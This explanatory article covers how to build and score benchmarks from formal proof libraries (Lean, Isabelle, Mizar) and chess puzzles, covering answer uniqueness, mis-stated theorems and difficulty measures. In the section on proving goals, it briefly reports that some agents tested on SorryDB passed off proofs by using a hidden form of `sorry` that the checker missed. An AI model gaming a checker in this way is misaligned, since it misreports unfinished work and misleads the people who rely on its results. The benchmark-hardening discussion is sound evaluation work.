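The first line gives the statement, with h as the name of the assumption. The other two lines are the proof. Before the first step, the proof state is:

```
n : Nat
h : 3 < n
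⊢ n = 2 ∨ 0 < n
```

The available facts come first, and the goal follows the ⊢ symbol. The step `right` replaces the goal with the right-hand half of the "or", 0 < n. The step `omega` calls an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which derives 0 < n from h. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

Lean would also have accepted `left` as the first step, but the goal would then have been n = 2, which is false when n is greater than 3. A legal step can therefore make a provable goal unprovable, much as a legal chess move can turn a winning position into a drawn or lost one, although someone writing a proof can undo the step.

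Commands such as `omega`, which Lean calls tactics, can be long and complicated programs. Each one must produce a full proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. A bug in a tactic therefore shouldn't lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

| In a game | In a formal proof |
|---|---|
| Archive of game records | Proof library and its revision history |
| Position | Proof state |
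| Move | Proof step |
| Referee | Kernel |

The revision history is useful because contributors often state a theorem before they prove it. In Lean they mark the gap with `sorry`. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) tracked these gaps in a project to formalise Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The number of gaps jumped whenever contributors added a new part, then fell as they filled in the proofs. A benchmark builder can take a goal from an older revision and use a newer one to confirm that a proof exists, as long as nobody changed the statement in between.

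### Extracting proof states

1. **Fix the version.** Check out one revision of the project, with the matching version of the proof assistant and its libraries, and build it. Drop projects that don't build.
2. **Replay the proofs and stop before each step.** Save the goal, the available facts, the file and the line. Isabelle includes a tool for this, Mirabelle, which Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues (2022), in *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer*, used to collect 5,000 goals. It records the goals before and after each step.
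3. **Save the context.** A goal from a real project often uses definitions from several other files, and nobody can solve it without them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, supply these definitions along with the statements of earlier lemmas (proved results that later proofs can use). They remove the lemmas' proofs and everything that comes after the target theorem in its own file.
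4. **Remove near-copies.** Letson and colleagues keep only the latest of any gaps with exactly the same goal. Consecutive goals in one proof also tend to be alike, so Desharnais and colleagues took 100 goals at regular intervals from each of 50 projects.
5. **Run automated provers on every goal.** This identifies goals that are too easy to keep, and the failures give a first indication of difficulty.

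### Results from Isabelle and Mizar

Researchers were running automated provers on recorded goals long before language models could attempt them. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool picks a few hundred facts that look relevant to a goal, translates the facts and the goal into a simpler logic, and calls several outside provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used, and a slower prover inside Isabelle proves the goal again from those facts alone, with the new proof going through Isabelle's kernel. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, this second proof follows from the design principle that users should not have to trust the automatic prover.

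The best-known early test, nicknamed Judgement Day, dates from 2010. In *Sledgehammer*, Böhme and Nipkow ran three provers on all 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle files, on subjects ranging from a security protocol to the fundamental theorem of algebra. With two minutes per prover, at least one found a proof for 54% of the goals, but Isabelle could confirm proofs for only 48%. Most of the unconfirmed proofs failed because Isabelle's internal prover ran out of time. Some of the external provers' proofs were wrong because the translation left out type information to save time.

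Many of the goals were also trivial. In the original files, 53% of the proofs were a single call to one of Isabelle's standard tactics. Böhme and Nipkow estimated a success rate of about 34% on the remaining goals. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer, a Practical Link* gives a similar figure of 38% for goals that the standard tactics can't prove.

Desharnais and colleagues repeated the exercise with 17 provers on their 5,000 goals. Together, the provers solved 3,508 (70.1%), but nobody then rebuilt the proofs in Isabelle. An earlier test on the Judgement Day goals had reached 76.7%, and one explanation the team offers is that those goals were relatively easy. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) used another 5,000 goals. Sledgehammer obtained proofs from external provers for 3,373 of them and failed to rebuild only 164 of those proofs in Isabelle.

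Mizar has supplied problems for automated provers for even longer. *Automated Reasoning and Presentation Support for Formalizing Mathematics in Mizar* (2010) describes its converter, which can produce a problem for each theorem and for each small inference inside a proof. A benchmark builder can therefore choose long or short items from the same text.

The Mizar results also show how much a prover's score depends on the lemmas it receives. In 2003, provers solved about 40% of the library's problems when given exactly the lemmas from the human proof, according to *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024). Ten years later, *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013) reported proofs of 40.6% of the theorems without that help. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues proved about 60% without those lemmas and 75% with them. A score on such a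 test means little unless the builder reports which lemmas the prover had.

### Lean benchmarks from real projects

Competition problems no longer separate the best systems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that runs many copies of Claude Fable 5 on one theorem. It proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. Such high scores are one reason to take goals from working projects, which have their own definitions and less tidy theorems.

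Two benchmarks from 2025 took test items from formal proofs on a small scale. In RLMEval, models must re-prove the main theorems of six Lean projects, and in FormalML they must fill gaps in proofs, mostly from two projects on optimisation and probability. The 2026 benchmarks in the table are broader.

| Benchmark | Items tested | Where they come from | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSoftBench | 500 | Finished proofs in 23 software-verification projects | 41.0% |
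| SorryDB | 1,000 | Open gaps in 78 projects | 30.3% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | Conditions that real software has to meet | 98.0% proved, 1.5% refuted |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | New statements about translated programs | 52.7% |

The NTP4VC and AEGIS scores are EasyProver's, from October 2026. The other two date from early 2026 and belong to Gemini models.

VeriSoftBench repeats the Mizar comparison with language models. Xin and colleagues used the human proof to identify the relevant definitions and lemmas. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.0% when given only those and 34.8% when given the whole project. Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped from 31.2% to 23.2%. Real users don't have a human proof to choose lemmas from, so the lower scores are closer to ordinary use.

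SorryDB contains 5,663 gaps, and the test uses 1,000 recent ones from the 78 projects. The score depends heavily on whether the model can see Lean's error messages. Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8% of the gaps in one attempt and 15.4% with 32 separate attempts, but 27.1% when it could use the error messages to correct its proof up to 16 times. All the systems together filled 35.7%.

These scores probably understate what current systems can do. The best specialised prover scored 3% in the original test of NTP4VC earlier in 2026. EasyProver has since settled 99.5% of the same items, using a newer model and far more computation. Nobody has reported a comparable run on SorryDB.

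The 341 tasks in *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) require more than filling a single gap. They come from 24 advanced mathematical texts, and mathematicians wrote and checked each target statement. The model gets the proof in ordinary mathematical language and has to write the missing definitions and lemmas as well as the Lean proof. Success depended more on whether the model could build those missing parts than on the field of mathematics. Because such a task tests much more than the choice of the next step, a failure is harder to interpret.

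### A failed search proves nothing

A statement follows from the axioms if the kernel accepts a proof of it, but the builder learns almost nothing about whether a statement is true when a prover fails to find a proof.

Judgement Day tested three provers on 1,240 goals that people had already proved. After two minutes each, the provers left 46% of the goals unsolved. Doubling the limit to four minutes let no prover solve more than ten additional goals. A benchmark builder who labelled the unsolved goals "unprovable" would have mislabelled all of them.

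A chess search can in principle finish, because the game tree is finite. Proofs have no maximum length and provability is undecidable in general, so failing to find a proof within a time limit, however long, does not reliably show that none exists.

To show that a goal is unprovable, the builder needs a counterexample or a proof of the goal's negation. In the worked example, the bad step `left` leaves the goal n = 2, with n > 3 as the only known fact. Setting n to 4 satisfies that fact but makes the goal false, so the goal is unprovable.

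The negation has to cover the facts as well as the goal. Suppose the fact is again that n is greater than 3, and the goal is n = 5. An attempt to prove "n is not 5" would fail, because n could be 5. But the full claim, that every number greater than 3 equals 5, is false, because n = 4 is a counterexample.

A counterexample also has to apply to the original goal, not just its translation. Sledgehammer passes only some of the available lemmas to the solver, and a necessary one may be missing. *Lean-SMT* (2025), which describes a similar link between Lean and outside solvers, warns that a solver can report a counterexample for this reason alone. False counterexamples can also reveal errors in a translation. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012) describes a 2005 run on 12,529 Mizar theorems in which provers solved 39% and found no counterexamples. Since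 all the theorems had human proofs, any counterexample would have exposed a mistake in the export.

This problem affects some Lean benchmarks more than others. Every VeriSoftBench item comes with a finished proof, so a perfect score is possible. Letson and colleagues collected SorryDB's gaps while the gaps were still open, and don't know how many are unprovable. The 64.3% that no system filled may include false statements as well as difficult theorems. Letson and colleagues suggest trying to prove the negation of each unsolved goal to find the false ones.

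AEGIS has the same weakness. EasyProver attempted 1,997 of the 2,000 sampled statements, proved 1,054 and refuted none, which leaves 943 undecided. Ganguly and colleagues had already removed statements that a quick search for counterexamples could refute, but some of the 943 may still be false.

### What to ask for instead of one right answer

Someone building a chess benchmark can require each position to have a single winning move. The same rule would exclude nearly every theorem, because a true statement has many proofs. In the worked example, `omega` proves the original goal without `right`, and an author could also cite a library lemma. Adding a detour through an irrelevant fact also makes a different proof. Three other kinds of question work better.

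**Prove the goal in any way.** The kernel then serves as the answer key, and the human proof only shows that the item is possible. The scoring program has to keep the statement fixed and reject any proof that contains `sorry` or relies on an unapproved axiom. The first version of Letson and colleagues' checker missed a hidden form of `sorry` that some of the agents they tested had used. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in older versions of Lean, which let a tactic report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem.

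A builder can also recheck the accepted proofs with a second kernel. Lean's Kernel Arena compares several independently written kernels on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

In one type of test item, the model must **choose the lemma that closes the goal**. The answer is short and easy to score, but the lemma in the human proof is often not the only suitable one. *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026) builds 801 such tasks from a Lean library for computer science, with 1,875 candidate results. It treats the results that appear in the existing source as a stand-in for the right answers, so a model that finds a different route loses credit. For the 69 problems in *LeanSearch v2* (2026), experts listed interchangeable lemmas and, where they could, the key lemmas of other proofs. Scoring against these lists is fairer, but experts need time to write them.

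A narrower question avoids the problem. Suppose the goal is 0 < n, with n greater than 3, and the options include these two lemmas:

- If a is less than b, then b is greater than 0.
- Every natural number other than 0 is greater than 0.

Both lemmas can lead to a proof, but only the first closes the goal in one step from the listed fact, because the second requires a proof that n isn't 0. If the instruction asks for the lemma that works in one step, Lean can try every option and the builder can keep the item when exactly one succeeds. Like the move limit in the Hex items, the one-step limit makes it possible to verify that an option fails.

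**Prove or refute the statement.** The model must supply a proof or a disproof, which the kernel checks. On NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 items, refuted 9 and left 3 undecided. Refutations were more common on VERINA, a set of 189 program-verification tasks. A system from the company Harmonic settled 183 of them and proved 160, which implies that it refuted the other 23. A benchmark that accepted only proofs would have counted those 23 as failures.

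Prove-or-refute tests need a reasonable number of false statements. The builder can make them by removing an assumption from a true theorem or shifting a bound by one, then proving the negation of the result. This proof is essential because a theorem sometimes stays true without one of its assumptions. For statements about concrete values, the Lean tool Plausible can look for counterexamples by trying sample inputs. The builder should leave out any item with neither a proof nor a refutation, because it has no answer key.

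### Mis-stated theorems

The kernel checks a proof against the Lean statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) makes this point about its own Lean proofs for nine open conjectures. Some of those proofs also assume geometric facts, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't contain them yet.

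Lean's arithmetic causes many of these mistakes. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. The statement a − b + b = a is therefore false for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, a total of 10,318 problems including copies. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the program certified an error, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted one another. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of these, largely because its files declare statements as axioms, which lets a model "prove" a theorem by citing it.

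These errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Other statements were easier to prove because they were weaker than the intended theorem, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

Contradictory assumptions are especially easy to miss, because anything follows from them. One CombiBench problem was meant to require that a number N be the smallest with some property, but the Lean version made this condition impossible to satisfy, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. A builder can catch such cases by using a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, though failing to find one doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent.

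Language models can help find mismatches between formal statements and their English versions, but people have to review the results. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) provides another 197 statements from 18 projects for testing such reviewers. 110 of them don't match the intended mathematics, but the statements were deliberately selected, so this share doesn't estimate how common errors are.

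Proof states from finished projects avoid much of this trouble. If the item shows the Lean goal and asks only for a proof of it, there is no English version to mistranslate. The risk returns when the builder rewrites the goal as a word problem or describes the score as a measure of success on the original theorem.

### Trivial goals

A proof library also contains thousands of goals that a standard tactic can close immediately, including the worked example. Xin and colleagues exclude any theorem that standard automation can prove by itself and require each remaining theorem to use at least one definition from its own project.

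Letson and colleagues kept such goals in SorryDB and reported a baseline instead. Standard tactics, with no language model, filled 8.4% of the gaps, more than Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 filled in one attempt. A tactic that searches the library for a matching lemma was especially effective on teaching projects, whose exercises often repeat theorems already in Mathlib.

Some goals that a tactic can close may still be worth keeping if models have to write their answers without running Lean, because the tactics filled some gaps that none of the language models could. If the test gives models access to Lean, those goals are trivial, since the models can call the same tactics.

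## Requiring one right answer

A theorem has many proofs, so a proof benchmark can't use a single answer key. Chess is more promising, because a position has only a few dozen legal moves and a program can compare them all. But there are several ways to define "the only move", and a position that meets one definition can fail another.

### Four criteria

- **Only one move keeps the game value.** Every other move turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.
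- **One move is better than the rest by a margin.** An engine rates the best move well above the second-best.
- **One move is fastest.** Other moves may also win, but they take longer.
- **Every move of the line is forced.** One of the first three criteria holds at each of the solver's turns until the solution ends.

Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has a king on e8, and White is to move. White's king blocks the pawn, which leaves four king moves. Kd6 and Kf6 both win, by the same method on opposite sides of the pawn. If Black answers Kd6 with Kd8, for example, play can continue e6 Ke8, e7 Kf7, Kd7, and the pawn becomes a queen. Kd5 and Kf5 only draw, because Black's king gets to e7.

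This position fails the first criterion because two moves keep the win, and the second because an engine that finds both wins will rate them about equally. Whether it meets the third depends on which distance the builder uses. The two moves tie on distance to zeroing, because White can push the pawn on the turn after either one. Their distances to mate could differ, because the board has four files on one side of the pawn and three on the other.

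| Position | Does only one move keep the value? | Does one move lead by a wide margin? | Is one move fastest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Kd6, pawn e5; Black Ke8 | Yes, Ke6 | Yes | Yes |
| White Ke6, pawn e5; Black Ke8 | No, Kd6 and Kf6 both win | No | Depends on the measure |
| White Kb6, Qc2; Black Kb8, Rd1 | No, taking the rook also wins | No | Yes, Qc7+ |
| World Under-18 ending, mate 370 moves away | Yes | No, after a one-minute search | Yes |
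| Lichess puzzle with two mates in 39 | No | Apparently, in a shallow search | No |

The last row comes from a Lichess forum thread, *i think puzzle uutff should be removed*. One user recalled a different puzzle in which two first moves both led to mate in 39. Another replied that the puzzle generator hadn't searched deeply enough to find the second win, and that the puzzle was no longer on the site.

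The first position in the table passes three tests but fails the fourth. After Ke6 Kd8, White has three winning moves.

The instruction has to match the criterion for a correct answer. In another thread, *error in new puzzle played only 50 times*, a user objected to a puzzle whose solution was mate in one, because two other moves kept advantages of 3.6 and 3.4 pawns. Someone replied that the instruction was to find the best move, not a winning move. A benchmark builder can avoid this argument by writing "Give the move that checkmates at once".

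### The margin rule

Lichess and Feng and his coauthors at Google DeepMind measure the margin in winning chances instead of centipawns. The conversion is

w(c) = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) − 1

where c is the engine's evaluation in centipawns, and w runs from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Lichess documents the same formula as a percentage from 0 to 100 and confirms that its puzzle generator uses winning chances.

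Feng and colleagues call a move unique if its w is at least 0.5 higher than the second-best move's. They tested thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 on about 44,000 Lichess puzzles and 30,000 other positions, and report that Lichess uses 0.7. These thresholds make sense only on the scale from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a win is at most 0.5 above a draw, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject every puzzle in which the second-best move draws.

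| Best move (centipawns) | Second-best move | Gap in w | Passes 0.5? | Passes 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +300 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes, just | No |
| +600 | +300 | 0.30 | No | No |
| +900 | +600 | 0.13 | No | No |
| 0 | −300 | 0.50 | Yes, just | No |
| +500 | 0 | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |
| +300 | −300 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

The first four rows all have a gap of 300 centipawns, but the rule treats them differently. Lichess explains in its documentation that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but nearly irrelevant in one that is already won.

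The rule also limits how good the second-best move can be. With a threshold of 0.7, a position fails if the second-best move leaves the solver more than about 168 centipawns ahead, however strong the best move is. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is about 298 centipawns. At 0.7, a position whose best move is worth +200 centipawns passes only if the second-best move leaves the solver about two pawns behind or worse.

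The curve describes results between people. It was fitted to 75,000 data points from Lichess games played in June 2022, with both players rated at least 2300 and at least eight minutes on the clock, according to the developer's project page, *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022). A w of 0.5 therefore estimates how such players fare from positions with that evaluation, and doesn't mean that the position is a theoretical win. Two moves can be far apart on this curve and still have the same game value, for example when one wins a queen and the other leads to a slow but certain win in a pawn ending.

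A position near the threshold can pass in one search and fail in another. In Lichess' sample of stored evaluations, three searches of one position score the same bishop move at 311, 292 and 186 centipawns. If the second-best move were worth exactly 0, the bishop move would pass the 0.5 test in the first search and fail in the other two. A builder should require the best move to pass the test in every search, not just the deepest one.

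Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that engine settings matter. Lichess had already applied the stricter threshold to its published puzzles, yet 4.75% of them failed the looser one when Feng and colleagues rechecked them. Differences in Stockfish version, search effort and the handling of mates could all have contributed to these failures.

Forced mates need a separate rule because they have no centipawn score. When Stockfish's main line ends in checkmate within 15 moves, Feng and colleagues ignore the margin and reject the position if the solver has any other mating line. In the disputed mate-in-one puzzle, counting mate as 1 puts it only 0.42 above the move worth 3.6 pawns, so the puzzle would fail the 0.5 test. It would pass the mate test if neither alternative led to a forced mate that the engine could find.

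### How much of the line has to be forced

The benchmark builder has to check that the first move is the only correct one. If the answer must include the whole line, the builder has to check the later moves as well.

Lichess requires each of the solver's moves to be an "only move", but accepts any checkmate when several moves give mate in one. The queen-and-rook position in the first table needs this exception. After Qc7+ Ka8, White can mate with the queen on a7, b7 or c8, so an answer key that listed only Qb7 would mark two correct answers wrong.

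Feng and colleagues are stricter about mates than about other wins. In a mating line, the solver must have only one way to force mate at each turn, while in other lines only the first move has to pass the margin test. In both cases the opponent plays the engine's top choice, so the check covers only one defence. A different defence might leave the solver with several good moves. That is harmless if the item fixes the opponent's replies, but it is a problem if the model plays against an engine that varies them.

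The site ChessPuzzle.net accepts several solutions. *Why ChessPuzzle.net is different* argues that a puzzle should end once the solver has a clear advantage, even if several good moves remain. Its example is a smothered mate, where a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. White can sacrifice the queen at once or repeat the knight checks first. Both moves keep the win, so the position has no unique solution under the first criterion, even though both belong to the same idea.

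Stopping at the last forced move seems the best compromise for a benchmark. It keeps the positions that ChessPuzzle.net aims to keep, and the answer is still a short, fixed string.

### What uniqueness buys and what it costs

A single answer makes scoring trivial, because nobody has to decide whether an unexpected move was good enough. It also makes guessing less likely to succeed. In a middlegame with 30 legal moves, a random move is right 3.3% of the time, compared with 10% if the answer key accepts three moves. If the model also has to find a second move, again with one correct move out of 30, the chance of guessing both is about 0.1%.

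Despite these gains, requiring one right answer narrows the sample and leaves few quiet positional moves. In Lichess' theme counts from August 2026, about 38% of the puzzles that passed its filter give the solver an advantage of at least 600 centipawns, 31% end in checkmate, and 30% give an advantage between 200 and 600. Even some mating patterns become scarcer. Feng and colleagues found few examples of Boden's mate and the Arabian mate among Lichess puzzles, and suggest that positions with these patterns often have more than one winning move.

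Uniqueness doesn't select for surprising moves either. Feng and colleagues also searched for counter-intuitive positions, mainly by measuring how deep Stockfish had to search before it settled on the solution. Less than 1% of the ordinary-game positions that had a unique best move were also counter-intuitive.

Requiring one right answer also gives whoever is solving the position information that a player in a game wouldn't have. Someone who knows that exactly one move wins can stop as soon as they find a win. They can also rule out moves without analysing them. For example, if two moves lead to mirror-image positions, neither can be the answer. Lichess treats this kind of information as a hint. When it launched its current puzzles, it said that players would earn fewer rating points for puzzles with a known theme, and that puzzles about reaching an equal position would appear only on request.

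Mixing in defensive positions makes the instruction less of a hint, provided every position has the same instruction. "Find the best move" reveals less than "White to play and win", but any instruction that promises a single answer is still a hint.

### Accepting more than one answer

A benchmark could instead accept every move that keeps the game value, give partial credit according to how much a move loses, or ask for all the correct moves. These options differ most in how well random guessing does. The table gives its average score in three pawn endings, all with White to move.

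| Position | Winning moves | Any winning move counts | Score by loss | List all winning moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Kd6, pawn e5; Black Ke8 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 24% | 1.6% |
| White Ke6, pawn e5; Black Ke8 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 54% | 6.7% |
| White Ke6, pawn e5; Black Kd8 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 63% | 3.2% |

The loss column uses Lichess' accuracy formula, with a win worth 100% and a draw 50%. In the last column, the guesser picks a random non-empty set of legal moves.

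**A benchmark can accept every move that keeps the position's game-theoretic value.** For positions with seven or fewer pieces, a tablebase lists all of these moves, so the answer key is exact. Accepting several moves makes guessing easier, but a builder can limit this by dropping any position where more than, say, a fifth of the legal moves are correct. That rule would remove the Ke6 position, even though its answer key is correct.

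This rule also causes trouble if the model has to play on, because it can keep the win forever without making progress. In *Training puzzles are too computerized*, the developer of an early Lichess trainer explained that he had wanted to allow longer mates, but the program got stuck repeating positions. He instead accepted mates of equal length, offered another try for mates one or two moves longer, and failed everything else. For lines that won material, he accepted moves within 5% of the best evaluation if they won the material quickly enough. A percentage tolerance is awkward because it allows 30 centipawns when the best move is worth 600 but only 5 when it is worth 100. Lichess later replaced these puzzles with a set designed to have single solutions.

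The margin rule can also apply to sets of moves. A builder could accept every move whose winning chances are within 0.1 of the best move's, and keep the position only if every other move is at least 0.5 below the worst accepted one. This allows positions with two or three good moves but still excludes those where the line between right and wrong moves is unclear.

**Score by loss of winning chances.** Lichess turns a loss into a score from 0 to 100 with this formula, where d is the drop in winning chances in percentage points:

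accuracy = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354d) − 3.1669

A move that reduces an advantage from 300 centipawns to 0 loses about 25 points and scores 31. A move that reduces an advantage from 600 to 300 loses 15 points and scores 50. An exact-match test would give both moves zero.

With partial credit, a benchmark can include quiet positions, but nearly every reasonable move scores well in them. In a roughly equal position, a move that loses 65 centipawns, like the rook move in Metge against Nagy, scores about 76. A move that loses 30 scores 88, so careless and careful play get similar scores. Lichess also warns that accuracy can be high in lopsided games even if the winning side plays clumsily.

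Subtracting the average score of a random legal move would correct for this, but the builder would have to evaluate every legal move, often about 30, while a uniqueness check needs only the best two. The scores also depend on a curve fitted to human games from 2022, so a builder who uses another engine should refit the curve or at least check that the evaluations mean the same thing.

**Asking for all the solutions** makes the answer in the Ke6 position the set {Kd6, Kf6}. A random guess is right one time in 15, and the instruction "list every winning move" doesn't reveal how many there are. The model also has to do more work, because it must find every win instead of just one. If all the items come from tablebase positions, this looks like the best of the three methods. It suits engine-checked positions less well, because an engine can't prove that the list is complete.

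Asking for all solutions changes what the test measures. A model that finds Kd6 but overlooks Kf6 would win the game but fail the item. The builder can record both whether the list is complete and whether its first move wins.

### Showing that nothing else works

A puzzle's printed solution shows only that one line works, so a builder who copies it into an answer key is assuming that someone has ruled out the other moves. Using Stockfish, Feng and colleagues found that some of the book puzzles they considered had more than one solution.

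*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), a benchmark from October, separates these two claims. In each of its 12 tasks, which are based on published chess compositions, the model gets a position and has to work out how it arose. In seven tasks, it has to construct a legal game of a specified length that ends in the position. Any such game earns full credit, because a program can replay it and the scoring doesn't depend on the game being unique. In four others, the model has to give the last moves before the position, which are the same in every possible game, and prove that they are. In the remaining task, it has to give both possible last moves.

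In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra was asked to reach a position in exactly 45 plies and produced a legal game of 47. That game proved only that 47 plies were enough, but the model concluded that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path from e8 to h5. In the reference solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives.

Pricope ran the model twice on each task without tools and twice with code execution.

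| Result | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Valid game of the exact length | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Correct last moves | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Correct last moves with a complete proof | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both possible last moves | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With code, the model found the right ending four times but ruled out the alternatives only once. A benchmark that compared only final answers would have counted all four as full successes. The rates are weak evidence of the model's general ability, because Pricope chose most of the tasks after seeing the model fail on them, and a model from the same family graded the proofs. The samples are also too small to show whether code made the proofs worse.

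The task with two last moves also shows a problem with notation. In both answers, a pawn on b7 captures on c8 and becomes a rook, but in one it captures a rook and in the other a knight. Both moves are written b7c8r in the usual computer notation, so a scoring program that compared those strings would treat the two required answers as one.

The benchmark's own answer keys are less certain than a tablebase result. The uniqueness arguments are written in ordinary language, and Pricope checked them by hand on a physical board. For the four tasks about forced endings, he hasn't supplied a complete game that reaches the position. If no such game existed, every claim about "all possible games" would be vacuously true. A uniqueness claim therefore needs evidence both that a solution exists and that there is no second one.

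For forward chess, a tablebase or a completed mate search can provide the second piece of evidence, but an engine's ranking is only an estimate.

A builder can also test whether a model understands why an alternative fails. In the position with White's king on d6, the tempting pawn push e6 only draws. The next item could give the position after that push and ask for Black's one drawing reply, Kd8. The answer is unique by the first criterion, and the item needs no written proof and can't be solved by looking for a win.

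## Setting and checking difficulty

A test can't rank models if they all solve nearly every item or almost none, even if its answer key is certain. The builder therefore has to estimate each item's difficulty from people's attempts, the work a solver has to do, or the results of other models.

### Ratings from human attempts

Lichess treats every attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the user and the puzzle. Solving the puzzle raises the user's rating and lowers the puzzle's, and failing does the opposite. Lichess calculates both ratings with Glicko-2, the system it also uses for games between people.

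The simpler Elo formula shows what the numbers mean. If the solver is rated S and the puzzle P, the solver's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((P − S)/400))

For a solver rated 1800 and a puzzle rated 2000, the power of ten is 10^0.5, or about 3.16. The solver's chance of solving the puzzle is therefore 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%. With equal ratings it would be 50%.

Glicko-2 also keeps a rating deviation for each puzzle, which is roughly the rating's standard error. It starts high and shrinks as people attempt the puzzle. A higher deviation moves the predicted result closer to 50%. If the puzzle in the example had a deviation of 350, a common starting value, the solver's predicted chance of solving it would be 32% instead of 24%.

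When Lichess launched its current puzzles, it warned that new puzzles would have volatile ratings and expected the ratings to settle within days. But the collection has since grown about ninefold. At the three million attempts a day that Lichess reported at launch, six million puzzles would average one attempt each every two days, and unpopular ones would get fewer.

The puzzle file lists each puzzle's rating deviation and number of attempts, so a builder can drop puzzles whose ratings are poorly measured. A rating of 1900 with a deviation of 100 means that the true rating is probably between 1700 and 2100. An 1800-rated solver would have a 64% chance of solving the puzzle if its true rating were 1700, but only 15% if it were 2100.

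These ratings are relative to the people who solve puzzles on Lichess, so a puzzle rating of 2000 doesn't correspond to a tournament rating of 2000. In Go, TsuGO's tiers are also tied to human ranks, but only approximately.

### Engine effort

Positions that nobody has attempted need another measure of difficulty. The simplest is the length of the forced line, but a long series of obvious checks can be easier than a short line that starts with a quiet move. The number of nodes an engine searches before it finds the answer partly accounts for this difference.

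Feng and colleagues preferred critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it chooses in its longest search. A shallow search stands in for a player's first impression, so a high critical depth suggests that the solution looks wrong at first. They tested this and other measures on 41 hand-picked positions, 21 of them counter-intuitive. The table shows how well each measure ranked those 21 ahead of the other 20, where a score of 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is random.

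| Measure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Depth at which Stockfish first finds the move | 0.74 |
| Nodes searched by then | 0.66 |
| Time taken by then | 0.60 |
| Gap between shallow and deep evaluations of the move | 0.32 |

Critical depth did best, though 41 positions is a small test, and a counter-intuitive puzzle isn't always a hard one. Feng and his coauthors also compared their final score, which relies mostly on critical depth, with the human ratings of about 36,000 Lichess puzzles. The correlation was 0.34, so the score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ratings. An earlier version did slightly better, at 0.37. That version mainly lowered a position's score if the solution was a capture or a check, or if the solver started in check. A builder who wants to predict human difficulty may therefore do as well with these easily computed features as with a deep search.

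Engine effort can also be misleading. When Feng and colleagues trained a model to generate puzzles with high scores, it sometimes produced positions where the defender could give pointless checks. These checks lengthened the search without making the idea any harder for a person.

Builders should turn off tablebases when they measure critical depth. Otherwise, the engine can look up endgame answers immediately, and even the hardest endgames will appear easy.

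### The hardness peak in SAT

The difficulty of a random SAT formula depends on its ratio of clauses to variables. In 3-SAT, the standard case, each clause contains three variables or their negations. With few clauses, many assignments work and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, contradictions appear early and the solver can quickly show that no solution exists. The hardest formulas lie in between, near a ratio of 4.26. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) reports that a random formula is equally likely to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable near this ratio.

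With 75 variables, a ratio of 4.26 means about 320 clauses. In smaller formulas, the peak in difficulty is broader and can shift, so a builder should locate it by running a solver on formulas of the intended size.

The peak doesn't seem to carry over to language models. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. The solver MiniSat made the most decisions near 4.26. The language models' counts of their own decisions showed no such peak, but these counts may be inaccurate, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of variables grew, and the 12 models, which included GPT-5, had little success on formulas with more than 25 variables.

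Like GPT-4o on SATBench, many of the models called most formulas satisfiable, so their accuracy fell at higher ratios regardless of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by pairing each satisfiable formula with an almost identical unsatisfiable one. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero.

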